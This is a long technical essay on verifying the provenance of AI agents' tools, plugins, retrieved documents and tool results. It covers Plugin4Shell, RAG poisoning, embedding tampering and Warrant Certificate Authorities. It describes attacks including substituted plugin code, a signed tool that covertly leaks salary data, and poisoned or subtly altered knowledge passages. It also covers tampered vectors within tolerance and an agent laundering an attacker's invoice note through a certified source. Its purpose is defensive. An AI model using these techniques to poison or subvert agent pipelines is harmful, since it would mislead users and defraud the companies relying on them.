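AI bills of materials extend the ingredient list of an SBOM to the parts of an AI system. The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have extensions for this. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) says they cover models, datasets, software frameworks, configurations and provenance. The paper also describes kBs-aibom, a program that builds such lists from running systems, including agents and document-retrieval services. The program marks each detail as declared, inferred or unresolved. This helps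 because a supplier's claim about which model it uses is weaker evidence than a digest computed from the model's files.

Koch warns against reading too much into a list. A bill of materials can show that a component is present, but it can't show that the component meets a requirement or that anyone authorized its use. For an agent, a useful entry might contain:

```
item:               update_bank_details (tool definition)
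source:             supplier-tools MCP server
server version:     2.3.1
definition digest:  sha256: 5d20...
signer:             [release workflow of the tool's publisher]
approved:           [name and date]
```

The inventory includes the definition digest because a tool's description can change while its version number stays the same. The publisher chooses the version number and doesn't have to change it when the text changes. On a remote server, the operator can rewrite a description between two requests without releasing any software. If the sentence "Details printed on an invoice count as approved" were added to the description above, the digest would change, but an inventory that recorded only version 2.3.1 would look the same as before.

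A tool's behavior can change even when its definition doesn't. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same test inputs to 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to give different responses although their pinned versions stayed the same. Three of them changed after the researchers reinstalled them at the same versions. A changed response isn't necessarily an attack, but checking the version or the definition digest wouldn't detect the change.

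Chen and colleagues propose recording a tool's responses to a set of test inputs when the company first approves it. Later, the software sends a secret selection of those inputs and compares the responses. If a registry contains N candidate tools, one of them the right one, the number of tests m that keeps the chance of picking a wrong tool below δ is

m > (2/γ²) · ln(2N/δ),

where γ is the average difference between a wrong tool's responses and the right one's, on a scale from 0 to 1. With nine candidates, a 5% chance of error and a large difference of 0.5, 48 tests are enough. If a wrong tool differs by only 0.1 on average, the number rises to nearly 1,200. Extra impostors add few tests, but a subtle impostor adds many.

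In an experiment with an agent, this check reduced the tasks contaminated by a substituted tool from 15 of 16 to 9, without lowering the agent's success rate. Two altered tools passed every time because none of the stored inputs triggered their changed behavior. A tool that answers correctly but secretly copies data elsewhere would also pass.

### Plugin4Shell

Coding agents install many of their skills and MCP servers as plugins, which package several such parts together. Marketplaces pin a plugin to a commit so that users get the reviewed version. On 17 September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed that four leading coding agents did not enforce those pins. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* names Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

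Each agent requested the pinned commit from Git but never checked what Git delivered. In some situations, Git uses a branch named by the repository's owner instead of the requested commit. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could therefore substitute different code. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) states that the agent would then report a clean installation at the pinned commit. The user didn't have to click anything, and the substituted plugin had the same access to files and systems as the agent.

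An attacker first needed control of the repository, for example through a stolen maintainer account. Gaining that control is difficult but not rare. In earlier research, AIR reported that 925 skills already in use could have been taken over through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR sells protection against such attacks, and its phrase "millions of agents" refers to agents that were exposed, not agents that were attacked.

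To repair the flaw, the agent only needs to compare the commit it fetched with the pinned commit and stop if they differ. A marketplace can't fully repair the flaw on its own, because the agent interprets the pin. Signing the marketplace's catalog wouldn't have helped, because the catalog was correct.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, released on 16 June, but didn't mention it in the release notes. OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0 and described the change in its changelog. AIR reported no fix for Copilot, although GitHub's documentation said pinned plugins were immune to this kind of change. Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI, which it is retiring for most users. Digital Matters found no advisory from any of the four vendors and no entry in the public CVE vulnerability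 catalog, so a company that relies on those sources to schedule updates could easily have missed the problem.

### Signed tools with hidden code

Plugin4Shell delivered the wrong code, but even a correct check does not help when a tool's genuine release, signed by its publisher, is malicious. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built such a tool to see how other defenses would respond.

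Their tool correctly extracts text from scanned documents, but it also stores documents from earlier calls. In their example, an agent gives the tool a salary sheet and later an invoice, which the tool is allowed to send to an outside text-recognition service. The hidden code adds the salary sheet to that request. The signature is valid, the tool matches its pin, and the service is on the list of permitted destinations.

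Aun and colleagues ran the tool in a six-call session with personnel, board, finance and public documents. It leaked data in all three trials when signatures and pins were the only protection, and in all three under each of the seven configurations of MCPGuard-Dynamic, a system from Meta that restricts the files and network destinations a tool may use. MCPGuard's stronger configurations did block a cruder tool that sent data straight to an unlisted destination. Across 91 further variants, a list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 that contacted an attacker's server and none of the 20 that used a permitted destination. MCPGuard isn't designed to inspect what goes to permitted destinations, so these leaks aren't a bug.

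The defense they propose, "germline execution", limits what the tool's code can read. The system starts the tool once, in a clean process that never receives user data. For each call, it copies that process, gives each copy only the documents that copy's destination may receive, and deletes the copies afterward. The copy that contacts the text-recognition service would have received the invoice but never the salary sheet, so the hidden code would have nothing extra to send.

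The researchers detected no leak in 153 attack runs with this defense. The comparison defenses, including a weakened version of their own system, leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. A call that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than restarting the tool for every call. An agent driven by a language model completed all seven of its test tasks.

The result depends on some demanding conditions. Somebody must label the documents correctly and decide which destinations may receive each label, and the copies must stay isolated from each other. The analysis excludes leaks through timing. The defense addresses only disclosure, so it would not cover a malicious payment tool that sent the right data to the right bank with the wrong amount.

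### Sixty pinned skills on one machine

Pinning takes little time to set up. *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how a small team at Workloft pinned 60 skills, plugins, marketplaces and local MCP packages on its main agent machine. A short script computes a digest for each unit from all its files. A daily scan takes about six seconds and sends an alert listing any files that were added, removed or changed. The script does not accept a changed unit as the new approved version for 14 days unless a person overrides the wait with a written reason.

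The team then planted ten test cases, and the script handled all ten correctly. The cases included an extra line in a skill's instructions, a new script that used a Git access token, a skill with a name close to a popular one, and an edit that preserved the file's size and timestamp. One case was a control in which nothing had changed, and the script correctly reported nothing.

The trial shows that the script works, but gives little evidence of how well pinning would protect anyone else. Digests detect changed bytes by design, so a lower score would have meant a programming error. The team wrote both the script and the tests, and ran them on one machine. Nobody tested whether a person who receives the alert can tell a harmful edit from a routine one, which is harder than detecting the change. Automatic warning labels for suspicious content help only a little, because 9 of the 60 known-good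 units would have triggered them if they had arrived as new.

The scan also only sends alerts, so nothing blocks an agent from loading a changed skill during the 14-day wait. A harmful change made just after the 04:00 scan could go unnoticed for almost a day. Moving the comparison into the harness, so that it runs when a skill is loaded, would solve both problems. The harness would still accept whatever was on the machine when the team created the original pins.

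### What registries and agent products check

MCP servers often reach users through ordinary package registries such as npm and PyPI, so some already come with attestations. These cover the uploaded package, but usually not the descriptions a running server sends. Whether a package has one also depends on the publisher's tools. Nesbitt found that npm supports provenance only for packages built on GitHub's or GitLab's cloud machines. RubyGems, the Ruby registry, merged automatic attestations in April 2026, also only for GitHub. Its installer checks an older kind of signature if the user asks it to, but few publishers sign that way.

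Attestations that nobody checks at installation can still help afterwards, as they did with axios. After the AI software company Ultralytics was compromised in December 2024, investigators used attestations to distinguish the malicious releases produced by its real workflow from a later batch that the attacker uploaded with a leaked token.

Linux distributions offer a stronger model. Nesbitt explains that Debian and Fedora build packages on their own machines, from source that vetted people supply, and then sign the result. A company could run an internal plugin marketplace in a similar way by reviewing each plugin, copying the approved files to its own server, signing them there and letting agents install only from that server.

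Agent products already support the last part of this. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced a common plugin format, published in August with Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. Administrators can block particular plugins or restrict installation to marketplaces they manage, and a separate list identifies approved MCP servers by address, command or name. The announcement describes no signature check. A server on the approved list could change its tool descriptions and remain approved. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that in November GitHub added a setting that forces skills, MCP servers and other additions to come through plugins. This gives administrators one channel to watch, but Plugin4Shell affected that same channel.

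Signing is further along for AI models than for the instructions they receive. Maruseac said that NVIDIA signs new models on its hub, and that Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, was working with his group to sign models on upload and verify them on its own servers. A company that wants to check skills and prompts when they load may have to build the check itself. Several coding agents, including Copilot, have hooks, which run a company's own script at fixed points and can refuse a tool call. A hook could compare every installed skill with its pinned digest before allowing a payment. The model might already have read a tampered skill by then, but it could not yet have acted on it through the payment tool.

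## Proving where retrieved documents came from

Unlike prompts and tools, retrieved documents vary with the question, because the harness picks them during the task. A company can still sign a whole collection beforehand and later show that a passage belonged to it.

Suppose the invoice company keeps its payment rules, supplier contracts and old correspondence in a searchable collection. For each passage, software computes an embedding vector, a long list of numbers that represents what the passage is about. Passages on similar subjects have vectors that point in similar directions, so the harness finds relevant passages by computing the question's vector and searching an index for the vectors nearest to it.

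### From the publisher's file to the context window

Every processing step produces new bytes, so a signature on a contract's PDF doesn't cover a passage cut from it. To link the passage to the PDF, the software has to record the digests of each step's input and output together.

| Step | What to hash | Who can sign | Link to the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | The bytes as received | The publisher, or whoever received the file | None, so everything later depends on this signature |
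| Extracted text | The full text | The operator of the extraction software | The file's digest and the software's version |
| Passage | The passage and its position | The operator of the indexing software | The text's digest, with start and end positions |
| Embedding vector | The stored numbers | Whoever computed them | The passage's digest, the embedding model and its settings |
| Index | A list of all passage and vector digests | The owner of the collection | Every passage and vector is on the list |
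| Retrieved passage | The text placed in the context | The harness | A proof that the passage is on the signed list |

For one paragraph of a contract, the record might look like this:

```
original file:   contract-0417.pdf, sha256: a1f3...
extracted text:  sha256: 62be...   [extraction software, version]
passage:         characters 8200 to 9150, sha256: d90c...
vector:          sha256: 07aa...   [embedding model, settings]
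collection:      version 212, root: 5c4e...
```

An auditor with the original file can repeat the extraction and cutting and should get the same digests. Matching digests would confirm that the company's software handled the file as recorded, but would not reveal a problem in the file itself, such as a line of invisible text. Recomputing the vector is less reliable, for reasons an attacker could exploit to some extent.

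### Proving that a passage belongs to a collection

One signature can cover an entire collection if the owner arranges the digests in a Merkle tree and signs the root. Take a collection of 57,638 documents. Each level of the tree halves the number of digests, and since 57,638 lies between 2¹⁵ (32,768) and 2¹⁶ (65,536), reaching a single root takes 16 levels. A proof for one document needs about one digest per level, and a SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes long, so the proof takes

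16 × 32 = 512 bytes.

Agents read passages rather than whole documents, so it is better to give each passage its own entry in the tree. At ten passages per document, the tree would have 576,380 entries and a proof would need 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

Hashing only the text of each passage would leave some ambiguity. *MerkleSpeech* (2026), a design for verifying parts of speech recordings, also includes the recording's identifier, the part's position and the processing settings. Adapted to text, the digest of passage i would be

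dᵢ = H(document digest + i + passage text + settings digest).

Including the document's digest prevents anyone from passing off a clause from an expired contract as part of the current one. The owner should also sign a version number and date with the root. Any change to the collection changes the root, so someone who investigates a January payment in March needs January's root.

*TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026) describes an earlier protocol by Shukla and Joshi, Proof-Carrying Answers, in which every retrieved passage comes with a signature and a Merkle proof. The system makes a claim only if all the passages supporting it pass the check, and otherwise declines to answer. The protocol relies on a single signer, and a passing check shows only that the passage is unmodified and came from a registered source.

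Checking passages isn't enough if text can reach the model by another route. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested an open-source system that answers questions about UK building rules. Besides storing passages, the system builds a graph of the things the documents mention and gives the model short descriptions from it. A filter withheld passages from any document whose digest was missing from an approved list. In one experiment, the unlisted document was a legitimate amendment, and its wording still reached the model through the graph descriptions in 14 of the 16 cases that could be measured. Poisoned text also reached the model this way. The filter could not check the descriptions because they did not record which documents they came from.

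The thesis recommends checking documents before indexing, which would keep an unapproved document from influencing the graph. Stored document summaries need the same precaution.

### Validly signed updates with false content

Each update to a document collection can add something false. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) describes an October 2026 study of updates on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, running a language model offline. The device received its documents as "knowledge packs" that contained passages, an index and a signed list of digests. The original pack held 950 passages from Wikipedia articles.

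The researchers compared two verifiers. The basic one checked the signature and the digests. The layered one also checked that the pack had a higher sequence number than the installed pack, had not expired, was signed with an unrevoked key, and contained an index built for the device's embedding model. The basic verifier accepted six of nine bad packs, including an old version, an expired pack and a pack signed with a revoked key. The layered verifier rejected all nine. Each verifier took about 4.5 milliseconds, while computing vectors for the 950 passages on the device took about 29 minutes.

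Even the layered verifier had a flaw in its first version. It accepted a signature from any trusted key but checked for revocation only on the key named in the pack. An attacker with a revoked key could therefore get a pack accepted by signing it with that key and naming the current one. The researchers found the flaw in review and repeated the tests after fixing it.

They then built a pack that met every requirement but contained false passages. They chose 30 questions that the model had answered correctly and wrote five passages for each, which restated the question and gave a wrong answer. They signed the pack with the publisher's current key, and both verifiers accepted it. On average, the false passages filled 2.9 of the 3 context slots for retrieved text. Correct answers fell from 30 to zero. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave a different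 answer to one.

Checks made after retrieval barely helped. A minimum similarity score removed none of the 14 planted answers, because the false passages resembled the questions more closely than genuine ones did. Using a second model to test whether the retrieved passages supported the answer also removed none, because the false passages did support the false answers. Searching the passages for the answer's exact wording caught one.

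This shows how much damage a compromised publisher can do, but the attack was not subtle. The false passages enlarged the collection by almost 16%, and a human editor might have noticed their repetitive form. The attack's success rate also varies between systems. In the building-rules experiment, five false passages per question produced the attacker's value in only 33 of 150 answers.

A careful insider could change a single number instead. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, tested such changes in passages written like US government guidance on taxes and benefits. Patil compared the vectors of the old and new passages using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Raising a $15,000 tax deduction to $65,000 gave a similarity of 0.9998. Defenses that look for passages with unusual vectors would have caught none of the 174 altered passages at two common thresholds.

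The reason is that many embedding models average over the word fragments in a passage. If a number takes up t of n fragments, changing it moves the average by at most

(t/n) · B,

where B is the largest change in any one fragment's representation. The size of the financial change doesn't appear in the formula. Patil's proof assumes that the surrounding fragments keep their representations, which isn't strictly true of modern models, but the measurements agree with its conclusion.

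RAGShield instead extracts each figure, identifies what it refers to and compares it with the figures other documents give for the same thing. It detected all 430 altered passages in a test on real tax documents. Patil generated the alterations and wrote the 120 patterns RAGShield uses to recognize tax and benefit terms, so the method might do worse on less predictable text.

### Vectors that don't match their text

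Knowledge packs often include precomputed vectors because computing them is slow on small devices. The publisher's signature covers both the text and the vectors, but it doesn't show that the vectors encode the text. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis investigated this gap in *Signed but Steerable* in November 2026. A dishonest publisher could supply harmless text with vectors that cause the wrong passage to be retrieved. A reviewer who read all the text would find nothing wrong, because nobody can tell what a vector means by looking at it.

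A verifier can recompute each vector and compare it with the published one, but two computers rarely get exactly the same numbers, even when both run the computation correctly. They round intermediate results and may add them in a different order. Low-precision arithmetic, which saves time and memory, produces much larger differences. The verifier therefore has to accept vectors that are close enough, which lets a dishonest publisher alter them within that tolerance.

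How much the tolerance gives away depends on how narrowly the right passage wins. For a question q, let θ_g be the angle between the question's vector and that of the right passage, and θ_c the angle to the closest wrong one. The difference is the margin:

m(q) = θ_c − θ_g.

A verifier that accepts any vector with a cosine similarity of at least τ to its own result tolerates a deviation of up to arccos τ. According to what the researchers call the margin law, an attacker can move a wrong passage into first place when the margin is smaller than that deviation. For a set of questions Q, the share at risk is

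HR(τ) = (number of questions in Q with m(q) < arccos τ) / (number of questions in Q).

Suppose the right contract clause is 40° from the question and the runner-up is 45° away, a margin of 5°. A tolerance of τ = 0.999 allows a deviation of 2.6°, and the question is safe. At τ = 0.99 the allowed deviation is 8.1°, and an attacker could make the runner-up rank first.

A company can calculate this share from untampered vectors and a sample of past questions, without attacking its own system. For the Wikipedia passages, the median margin was 5.2° with the embedding model BGE-M3 and 7.4° with MiniLM.

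| Minimum similarity τ | Allowed deviation | Questions at risk, BGE-M3 | Questions at risk, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact match) | 0° | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99999976 (rounding differences between processors) | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% |
| 0.904 (low-precision arithmetic) | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% |

These figures cover only questions for which an honest search puts the right passage first, and they assume the attacker knows the question's exact wording. An attacker who knew only other questions about the same passage could affect 4.5% and 2.3% of questions at τ = 0.999, but 81% and 44% at τ = 0.904. The lowest tolerance comes from measurements of MiniLM, so the BGE-M3 figure at that tolerance is only a rough guide.

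To measure the effect on answers, the researchers added a note claiming the requested information wasn't in the collection, and asked the Raspberry Pi's model 100 questions. With the loosest tolerance, the note reached the context for 94% of the questions, and the share of correct answers fell from 0.75 to 0.39, mostly because the model declined to answer more often. At τ = 0.999, the note reached the context for only 2% of questions, and the share of correct answers was 0.74. This is much better than the table might suggest, because the margin law counts any wrong passage that could take first place, often one on nearly the same subject, while an unrelated note has much further to move.

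Large databases make the problem worse because they compress their vectors. One common method replaces groups of numbers with codes from a shared table, called a codebook. The stored vector is then approximate, so an audit that compares it with a recomputed one has to allow large differences. In a test on 57,638 financial documents, the researchers tampered with one stored vector for each of 60 questions. All 60 vectors passed the audit, and the attacker's document ranked first for a quarter of the questions.

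The verifier can close this gap by comparing the codes themselves. It computes the vector from the text, compresses it with a codebook from a source it trusts, and requires the stored codes to match its own. Small rounding differences usually disappear because nearby values receive the same code. If a value is so close to the boundary between two codes that rounding could produce either one, the verifier accepts either but replaces the stored code with its own, so the publisher can't exploit the ambiguity.

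This check caught all 60 tampered vectors. Once the researchers had set the width of the boundary zone, it also accepted every untampered vector in their samples on three kinds of computer. Both researchers work for a company that develops commercial software in this area, but they have published their code and data. The check doesn't cover other parts of an index, such as the links between neighboring vectors that many databases use to speed up searches.

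A company with enough computing power can more simply ignore the supplied vectors and compute its own. With the smaller embedding model, a laptop processed all 57,638 documents in under five minutes. The company may still want to compare codes before discarding the supplied vectors, because a mismatch is evidence that somebody tampered with them.

Even with correct vectors, an outside search service could return a genuine passage that isn't the best match, such as a clause from a superseded contract, and its Merkle proof would still be valid. Zero-knowledge proofs can help because they let a service prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing its data. *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents proofs that the returned passages match the index, settings and version the service promised. *VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that for a 37-gigabyte dataset,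 a proof took 96 seconds to produce and 3 seconds to check. Waiting that long for every search would be impractical for most agents, but it could be acceptable before a large payment.

### Certification by reviewers

None of these checks can tell whether a document is correct. TrustRAG, the design by Liu and colleagues, adds a committee of experts who score documents before anyone searches for them. A shared blockchain record holds digests of each document's content, vector and metadata. Reviewers then give scores from 0 to a maximum, which is 10 in the prototype. The system hides individual scores so that nobody can bribe or punish a reviewer for a particular vote. It also checks that every vote comes from a registered reviewer, falls within the range and isn't a duplicate. A document's credibility is

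w = (sum of scores) / (number of reviewers × maximum score).

If five reviewers give a contract 9, 8, 10, 7 and 9, its credibility is 43/50, or 0.86. The formula divides by the number of registered reviewers, so a new contract that only two of the five had read could score at most 0.4.

The search then ranks documents by

α · similarity + β · w,

where α and β set the weight of each part. An unapproved document can therefore still come first if it resembles the question closely enough. In the Raspberry Pi test, the best match had an average similarity of 0.80 for the poisoned questions and 0.60 for ordinary answerable ones. With those values, a genuine passage with a credibility of 0.86 would beat a false one with zero only if β were at least about a quarter of α. Refusing documents below a minimum credibility would be safer.

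The computing time is short. On a laptop, the proof for one vote took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds with the faster of two methods, and combining 100 votes took about 1.1 seconds. The reviewers' work, which Liu and colleagues did not time, would take far longer. If five people each spent five minutes on every document in a collection of 57,638, they would need about 24,000 hours in total, or roughly 12 years of full-time work for one person.

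Liu and colleagues also state that a high score means endorsement, not truth, and that the system can't help if enough reviewers collude or judge badly. The vector's digest has the same weakness as signed packs, because it can reveal a change to the vector but doesn't show that the vector encodes the text.

Hidden votes and blockchains are most useful when the reviewers work for organizations that don't trust each other, such as competing hospitals or banks. The invoice company could get much of the benefit by having two named employees sign each new version of its payment rules. *Signed but Steerable*, by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, describes a similar division of duties, in which one key is enough to add passages but changing or deleting existing ones takes several editors' signatures. That rule would not have stopped the poisoned pack, which only added passages, so additions to sensitive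 collections also need a second signature.

Automatic screening is not yet a good substitute for these reviewers. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested whether a small language model could find updates that quietly changed a fact, and it did worse than chance. It tended to treat a near-copy with one altered fact as consistent with the original.

### Pages from the open web

Most web pages carry no signature from their publisher, so the harness has to create the first record itself. When it downloads a page, it can sign a fetch record such as this:

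```
requested address:   [supplier's payment page]
final address:       [address after any redirects]
time:                2026-12-01 09:14:03 UTC
server certificate:  sha256: 77d1...
response body:       sha256: e3b9...
extracted text:      sha256: 1f60...
fetched by:          [identifier for the accounts harness]
```

The record shows what a server returned, but not who wrote it. A forum page may contain text from hundreds of strangers, and a hacked site delivers the attacker's text from the correct address. Servers can also send different pages to different visitors, so a site could show hidden instructions only to software that looks like an AI agent. An employee who opened the page later would see nothing unusual. To investigate, the company would need the saved page as well as its digest.

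Outsiders also have to trust that the harness hasn't fabricated a page. An encrypted web connection lets the harness verify that it has reached the right server, but it doesn't normally sign the page in a way that a third party could check later. If an independent service downloaded the same page at about the same time, its copy would provide some confirmation.

Signed web responses would provide better evidence. HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard from 2024, lets a server sign chosen parts of a response, including a digest of the content. The harness could keep the signature and show it to an auditor. But the signature identifies whoever controls the server's key, so a forum would sign strangers' posts as well as its own rules. The harness also needs a reliable way to find the right public key, which the standard leaves to each application.

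Content Credentials, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), can record more of a file's history. The standard attaches a signed "manifest" that describes where the file came from and how people edited it. Publishers can use it for photos and video, and C2PA added support for plain text documents in version 2.3, launched on 9 February 2026.

PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists three ways to attach a manifest to text under version 2.4. A web page can hold it in a script or link tag, and a structured file can hold it in a comment or an opening block. For ordinary text, the software encodes the manifest in invisible characters.

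These methods work poorly with the way agents read. Text extraction often discards tags and comments. Invisible characters can also hide prompt injections, and a harness that removes them for safety would remove the credentials stored in them too. The harness would therefore need to verify the manifest before extracting or cleaning the text. Splitting the page into passages is also a problem, because a signature on the whole page can't be checked against one paragraph alone. The harness would need to keep the original page and the passage's position in it.

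The Unicode Consortium's *embedded metadata in plain text*, a 2026 document in its register, also objects that the scheme uses valid characters in a way that breaks the Unicode Standard's rules for them. That makes it riskier to assume that other software will preserve them. C2PA also allows publishers to keep a manifest in a separate repository, which avoids invisible characters but requires the harness to look up the manifest.

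Whichever method a publisher uses, the harness must also recognize the signer. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) set up a working group to manage a list of verified news publishers, with certificates they can use to sign their content. IPTC's WordPress plugin automatically signs a site's images and videos, but its description doesn't mention signing article text. An agent could therefore find a valid credential from a verified publisher on a page whose text is unsigned, so the harness should record which part of the page each signature covers.

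## Signing the results that tools return

A company can approve a prompt or a contract clause before its agent starts work, but a tool's result doesn't exist until the agent asks for it. Software therefore has to sign each result when the tool returns it, without a person reading it first.

Suppose the invoice company wants its agent to check new bank details before changing them. A bank runs a service that reports whether an account belongs to a named company. A software vendor runs an MCP server that passes the agent's questions to the bank and turns each reply into a short sentence. The invoice company's harness, or a gateway that handles all its tool calls, then puts the sentence in the context window. Any of these three parties could sign.

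| Signer | What a valid signature shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data source (the bank) | The bank gave this answer | Whether the answer is correct, and whether the model saw it unaltered |
| Tool server (the vendor) | The vendor's server returned this result | Whether the bank gave the same answer, or whether the server contacted the bank at all |
| Harness or gateway (the company) | The company's software received this result from that server | Whether the server was honest, and whether the software recorded every call |

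The bank's signature is the best evidence for an outsider, because the company can't produce it alone. It is also the hardest to get, because the bank has to build a signing service and the vendor's server has to pass on the bank's original reply along with its own sentence, since the signature covers only the original. The company can add its own signature without anyone's cooperation, which probably explains why much of the working software has the company sign.

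### Warrant Certificate Authorities

The most detailed plan for source signatures is *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)* (Bondar, 2026), an Internet-Draft from March 2026. It borrows the model of website certificates, where an authority certifies who operates a site but doesn't judge its pages. A root authority would certify warrant authorities for fields such as health, law and weather. Each warrant authority would audit the organizations that act as sources and certify their signing keys for its field. A source's certificate should last at most a year, and renewal requires another audit.

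All tool calls pass through a "provenance layer" between the agent and the sources. The bank check would work like this:

1. The agent sends its question with a nonce, a random value that it uses only once. The layer records both.
2. The layer looks up the bank in a registry and checks its certificate. If the registry doesn't list the bank, the layer refuses the call.
3. The layer forwards the question, the nonce and the agent's identity to the bank.
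4. The bank works out the answer, adds the time, signs everything and replies.
5. The layer verifies the signature.
6. The layer builds a "warrant certificate" from the signed answer, the bank's certificate and the chain of certificates up to the root authority.
7. The layer adds the exact question and answer, with the certificate, to a hash-chained log.
8. The layer delivers the answer and certificate to the agent, or sends a rejection notice. Rejected data must not enter the context window.

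The bank's signature covers five fields:

signature = Sign(bank's private key, H(question + answer + time + nonce + agent)).

Each field prevents a different substitution. Signing the question stops an attacker from presenting "yes, the account matches" as the reply about another account, and signing the answer stops the attacker from changing "no" to "yes". The nonce stops someone from replaying last week's reply to the same question, because the layer expects the new value. The time shows when the bank answered, since an auditor may not know when the agent generated the nonce. The agent's identity stops anyone from passing a reply meant for one agent to another.

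The software also puts each field's length before the field. Joining "ab" and "c" gives the same bytes as joining "a" and "bc", so if the software omitted the lengths, an attacker could move text from the question into the answer without changing the digest.

Bondar estimates that the cryptography adds less than a millisecond per query. The layer may rely on a saved revocation status for up to 24 hours, so someone who stole the bank's key might be able to use it for a day after the authority revoked the certificate.

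A company could adopt the scheme in stages, which Bondar modeled on SLSA's levels:

| Level | What it requires | Adoption cost | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAL-0 | Nothing | None | Exploratory research |
| WAL-1 | A log of sources and their responses, with signatures optional | Minimal: software between the agent and its tools | General information retrieval |
| WAL-2 | Certified sources sign their responses, and the layer verifies them | Moderate | Business intelligence |
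| WAL-3 | Every call goes through the layer into a hash-chained log, agents sign their queries, and a safeguard stops agents from certifying their own statements | Highest | Medical decisions, legal research, financial trading |

"Moderate" looks optimistic for WAL-2. The invoice company could reach WAL-1 on its own, but WAL-2 requires every source to build a signing service and pass an audit. Somebody would also have to set up the authorities, and the draft gives only examples of them.

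The draft also treats the tool and the source as one party, although many MCP servers wrap someone else's data. Bondar suggests that MCP servers sign the results. In the bank example, the vendor would then sign its own sentence, and the certificate would identify the vendor, not the bank.

Refusing every unregistered source is a bigger obstacle. Blocking the invoice would have prevented the attack, but an accounts agent has to read mail from strangers to do its job. The company could apply the scheme only to tools that confirm facts before a payment, but would then fall short of WAL-3, which covers all external data.

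### Certifying sources instead of answers

The draft grew out of an earlier paper, *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026). Romanchuk and Bondar use "semantic laundering" for cases where a system accepts a poorly supported statement because it arrived through a trusted interface. For example, a system might accept a rumor from a web page because a search tool returned it. They argue that better models, or a second model acting as judge, can't solve this because the system's design doesn't separate delivering a statement from justifying it.

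In the WCA draft, Bondar applies this argument to any intermediary that evaluates content. The intermediary has to decide where each statement begins and ends, choose a standard form for it, and rate how well supported it is. When there are too many statements to examine, the rating becomes a formality, and the label "certified" can make weak claims look strong. Source audits, by contrast, happen at registration and renewal, so the work doesn't grow with the number of queries.

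This is a good argument about workload, but WCA's own certificates have the same weakness as the intermediary's label. They give every answer from a source the same weight within its field:

W(answer) = W(source, field) if the certificate is valid, and 0 otherwise.

The draft's opening example is a trusted interface that returns material from a retracted study. Yet its sample list of certified sources includes PubMed, a database of medical papers. PubMed can return a retracted study, and the signature on that response would be valid. The agent would still have to notice the retraction. This wouldn't count as laundering under the draft's definition, which requires that no institution signed the statement, but like the poisoned knowledge pack, it could still mislead the agent.

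Bondar acknowledges that the scheme doesn't protect against inaccurate sources, sources that answer outside their field, or an authority that colludes with a source.

Certifying sources is still reasonable if the aim is to establish who is responsible. If the bank wrongly confirmed the thief's account, the company could prove what it asked and what the bank answered. Before a large payment, the company could also ask a second, independent source.

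### An agent that reads its own words back

If an agent can write to a certified source, it can give an attacker's text the authority of the company's own records. Suppose the company registers its supplier database as a source and lets the mail agent update it. The mail agent reads the doctored invoice and writes "new bank details approved" in the supplier's record. When an agent later looks up the supplier, the database returns the note with a valid signature, and the layer issues a certificate. If the same agent wrote and read the note, it has certified its own statement, which Bondar calls "self-licensing".

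To prevent this, Bondar proposes a separation rule called non-interference. An agent must not be able to write to a registered source, control one, or influence any system that feeds one. Bondar tested the rule with a model checker, a program that explores the states a simplified description of a system can reach. With the rule, the checker explored 286 states and found no self-licensing. Without it, the checker found a case of self-licensing after three state changes.

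The counterexample is more useful than the clean result because it shows how few steps the loop takes even when every signature is valid. The clean result applies only to a small model that assumes the separation holds. Real companies may struggle to maintain that separation, especially the ban on indirect influence. For example, an agent that corresponds with suppliers could persuade one to change an entry in a business directory, and a registered source might later import that entry.

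Bondar offers three remedies:

- **Read-only access.** Agents can't write to registered sources. Bondar considers this the strongest remedy.
- **Checking who wrote the data.** If an agent wrote an entry, the entry gets zero weight when that agent reads it.
- **Institutional review.** Data written by an agent goes through a process such as peer review or quality control before the source can return it with a certificate.

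The second remedy would fail in the invoice case if the mail agent wrote the note and the payment agent read it, because the rule compares only the writer with the reader. The rule would need to cover every agent the company runs. Read-only access would work, but it would stop the mail agent from updating supplier records. Review seems the best fit. The mail agent could put proposed bank details in a separate table, and an employee could phone the supplier before moving them into the certified one. The draft is inconsistent about whether review is enough for WAL-3, since one passage accepts any of the three remedies and another doesn't mention review.

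### What MCP servers have to sign

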